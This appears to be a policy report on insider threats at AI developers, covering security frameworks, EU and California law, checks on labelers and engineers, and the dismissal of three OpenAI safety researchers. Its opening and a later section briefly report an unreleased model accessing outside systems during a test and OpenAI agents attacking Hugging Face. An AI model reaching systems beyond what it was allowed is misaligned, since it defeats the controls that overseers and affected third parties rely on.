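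More recently, OpenAI said it was restricting permissions and network access across its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is making these changes because of how AI agents behaved, but limiting outgoing connections also makes theft harder for people.

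Other developers' frameworks cover insiders in less detail. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security comparable to RAND's SL2 for models that could help people make weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's scale includes insiders only from SL3, so the SL2 recommendation does not cover a determined employee. Meta's February 2025 framework would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team. In August 2025 xAI aimed to prevent theft by motivated attackers other than governments, which leaves out an employee working for a foreign state. These details may be out of date because developers revise their policies often; Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

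Developers publish even less about what they require of vendors. OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers requires them to provide channels for whistleblowers and ban retaliation, according to a 2024 letter from Senator Schatz's office. Such a channel is of limited use if the vendor's managers are corrupt, as some at Coinbase's contractor allegedly were. Anthropic's policy does not specify how vendors should screen labelers or how often anyone should recheck their work.

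### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware that holds them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

That chapter explicitly covers insiders. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, training in recognizing and reporting insider threats, and checks for tampering with training data. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims. A labeler who cannot read or change the weights would not need a background check, but the developer would still have to check the data for tampering.

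California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company prevents insiders and outsiders from changing or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The law lets the company choose its controls, and this requirement does not cover labels or test reports.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowing by employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. The law does not cover a vendor's labelers, or disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. European whistleblower law is broader in one respect, because it covers people who work for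 contractors and subcontractors, though it may not help labelers outside Europe, such as those in Nairobi.

In late September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Whether either sets rules for personnel remains unconfirmed. Two weeks later, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers wanted tighter controls on what employees at AI companies can see.

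### Which measures suit which jobs?

Nobody appears to have published a test of these measures against corrupt insiders at an AI developer, so the ratings below depend on evidence from other fields and on judgment.

| Job | Suitable measures | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General labelers | Independent repeat ratings by randomly chosen people, hidden test items | Moderate: random rechecks were part of a package that made pollution auditors more honest |
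| Expert labelers and rubric writers | A second expert rechecks a random share of the work | Weak: honest experts may disagree |
| Reviewers at vendors | The developer rechecks a random share of decisions | Moderate, for the same reason as general labelers |
| Red-teamers and outside testers | Random assignment, payment that does not depend on the result, repeat tests | Moderate: a randomized trial supports the combination, but in another industry |
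| Junior infrastructure engineers | Temporary access, approval by a second person, limits on outgoing data | Weak for two-person approval, which had mixed results in laboratory games; the case for data limits rests on arithmetic |
| Data-center technicians | Encrypted drives, control of portable storage | Judgment |
| IT help-desk staff | A second approval before resetting a powerful account | Judgment, supported by the theft at C&M Software |
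| Cleaners and other facilities staff | Locked screens, escorts in sensitive rooms, sweeps for recording devices | Judgment |
| Everyone | A safe way to report approaches | Weak: one clear success at Tesla and a few reports in tennis |

Developers should prioritize the measures for vendors' reviewers and outside testers, because these jobs combine influence with little supervision and the evidence that rechecking works is fairly good. The developer, rather than the vendor, should choose which work to recheck and who rechecks it, because a vendor can steer checks away from its weakest teams and a corrupt manager there can protect a friend.

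Two-person approval for engineers needs an exception for emergencies. An engineer fixing a failure at 3 a.m. may not be able to wait for a colleague, so a company could allow temporary access and have someone review it the next morning. But an engineer with a fast connection could send the weights out long before then, so the exception should never let one person raise the limit on outgoing data. Engineers should not choose their own second approver, and the approver should have enough time and knowledge to understand the request.

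A reporting channel can deter corrupters even if most people never use it. If someone approaches five workers and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the company has a 23% chance of hearing about it. If a safer channel raises each worker's chance to 20%, the company's chance rises to 67%. Labelers should be able to report to the developer as well as the vendor, and the developer should make sure that a worker who reports an offer doesn't lose work as a result. The developer should also accept late reports, which may still be useful.

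### The costs of surveillance and secrecy

Monitoring can help investigators. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that prosecutors in that case cite security footage and questions the engineer allegedly asked a workplace tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. He is presumed innocent. This evidence comes from company premises and systems, so the case does not show that an employer needs to monitor its staff's private lives.

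Wider surveillance could make corruption more likely. In Greenberg's study, factory workers stole more when managers barely explained a pay cut, and employees may also resent unexplained monitoring. Some will evade it, as one of Mercor's experts did when she switched off the software that tracked her. A corrupter who stole a file of employees' debts, illnesses and family troubles, or bribed someone to share it, could also use it to find vulnerable staff. Recording who opens sensitive files carries less of this risk than collecting information about employees' personal lives.

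Strict secrecy agreements can stop honest people from speaking up. A labeler who is offered a bribe may have to describe a confidential project to report it, and may fear that doing so would break the agreement. Developers and vendors could tell workers explicitly that they may report approaches and suspected crimes. American trade-secret law already protects employees and contractors who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, but labelers may not know that.

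The public also has an interest in some disclosures that companies would prefer to prevent. Workers at Sama told newspapers about the intimate footage they had to watch for Meta, and Sama later lost the contract. In 2024 current and former staff of leading AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that VentureBeat reproduced. They asked companies not to ban criticism of risks, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The last request is the hardest to reconcile with security, because an employee may wrongly believe that a secret reveals a danger, and publishing it can't be undone.

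Anthropic tries to protect both secrets and internal criticism. Its policy promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, and says agreements with employees will not stop them from publicly raising safety concerns. Since July 2026, however, it has promised unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The others receive versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made this change because some information is too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. The change limits what a corrupt employee could leak, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice an error or omission.

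### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 the conflict between secrecy and openness became public at OpenAI. The company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside inquiry into it. OpenAI's handling of the investigation had already drawn some distrust. In September, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that the company may have limited METR's audit.

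OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said its work required "a high degree of trust" but did not detail what they had done.

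In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press about a model that might be harder to monitor. They said the company was still writing its rules on outside contacts during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni had been working on agreements between companies to keep AI systems monitorable. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

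Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and could not remove it herself. She also said that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, but said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

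The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have proof it cannot publish without revealing more secrets or private information about the three. But its refusal to give details makes the accusation hard to answer. An independent reviewer might be able to resolve the dispute by examining the evidence in confidence.

Some precautions would have helped whichever account is true. Access to an executive's inbox could expire automatically, so that security would not depend on the IT department acting on a request. A written record of what employees may tell an evaluator, and who approved it, would help distinguish a leak from authorized work. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind, and according to NPR, a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations.

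The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. NPR reports that OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published later, lists METR among the assessors. The effect on other employees is harder to observe. Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next. If colleagues believe her, they may also hesitate to report a bribe offer or their own security mistakes, even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three.

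### Who should pay for checks on subcontracted workers?

Suppose 1,000 labelers each work 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, the medians in the American survey. Their wages come to $435,000 a week. Having other people repeat a random 10% of the work would add about $43,500, while getting three ratings for every item would add $870,000. These figures exclude vendors' fees and management, but they suggest that a developer can afford random rechecks more easily than three ratings for every item.

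The developer should pay for the rechecks, since it will use the data and can compare work from several vendors. If the vendor has to pay, it will be at a disadvantage against rivals that skip the rechecks, unless the developer can tell the difference. A subcontractor further down the chain may have even less money to spare. The developer should also pay the checkers directly, so that they don't depend on the vendor they are checking.

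Vendors still need a reason to hire carefully and supervise their staff. A contract could make them redo work that fails a recheck and pay part of the loss if they ignored clear warnings. Very large penalties might encourage a vendor to hide a corrupt worker, so prompt reporting should reduce the penalty. But a small subcontractor could never repay a loss as large as Coinbase's, and a vendor may close before anyone discovers the damage, as Sama's liquidation suggests.

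The developer could also require minimum pay, notice before a project ends, and payment for time spent on security training or reporting an approach. It would need to check that the money reached the workers, for example by comparing payroll records with what labelers report anonymously. Developers may resist because a court or labor agency could decide that this much control over contractors' conditions makes the developer their employer too. Developers would then have the legal duties that they had outsourced the work partly to avoid.
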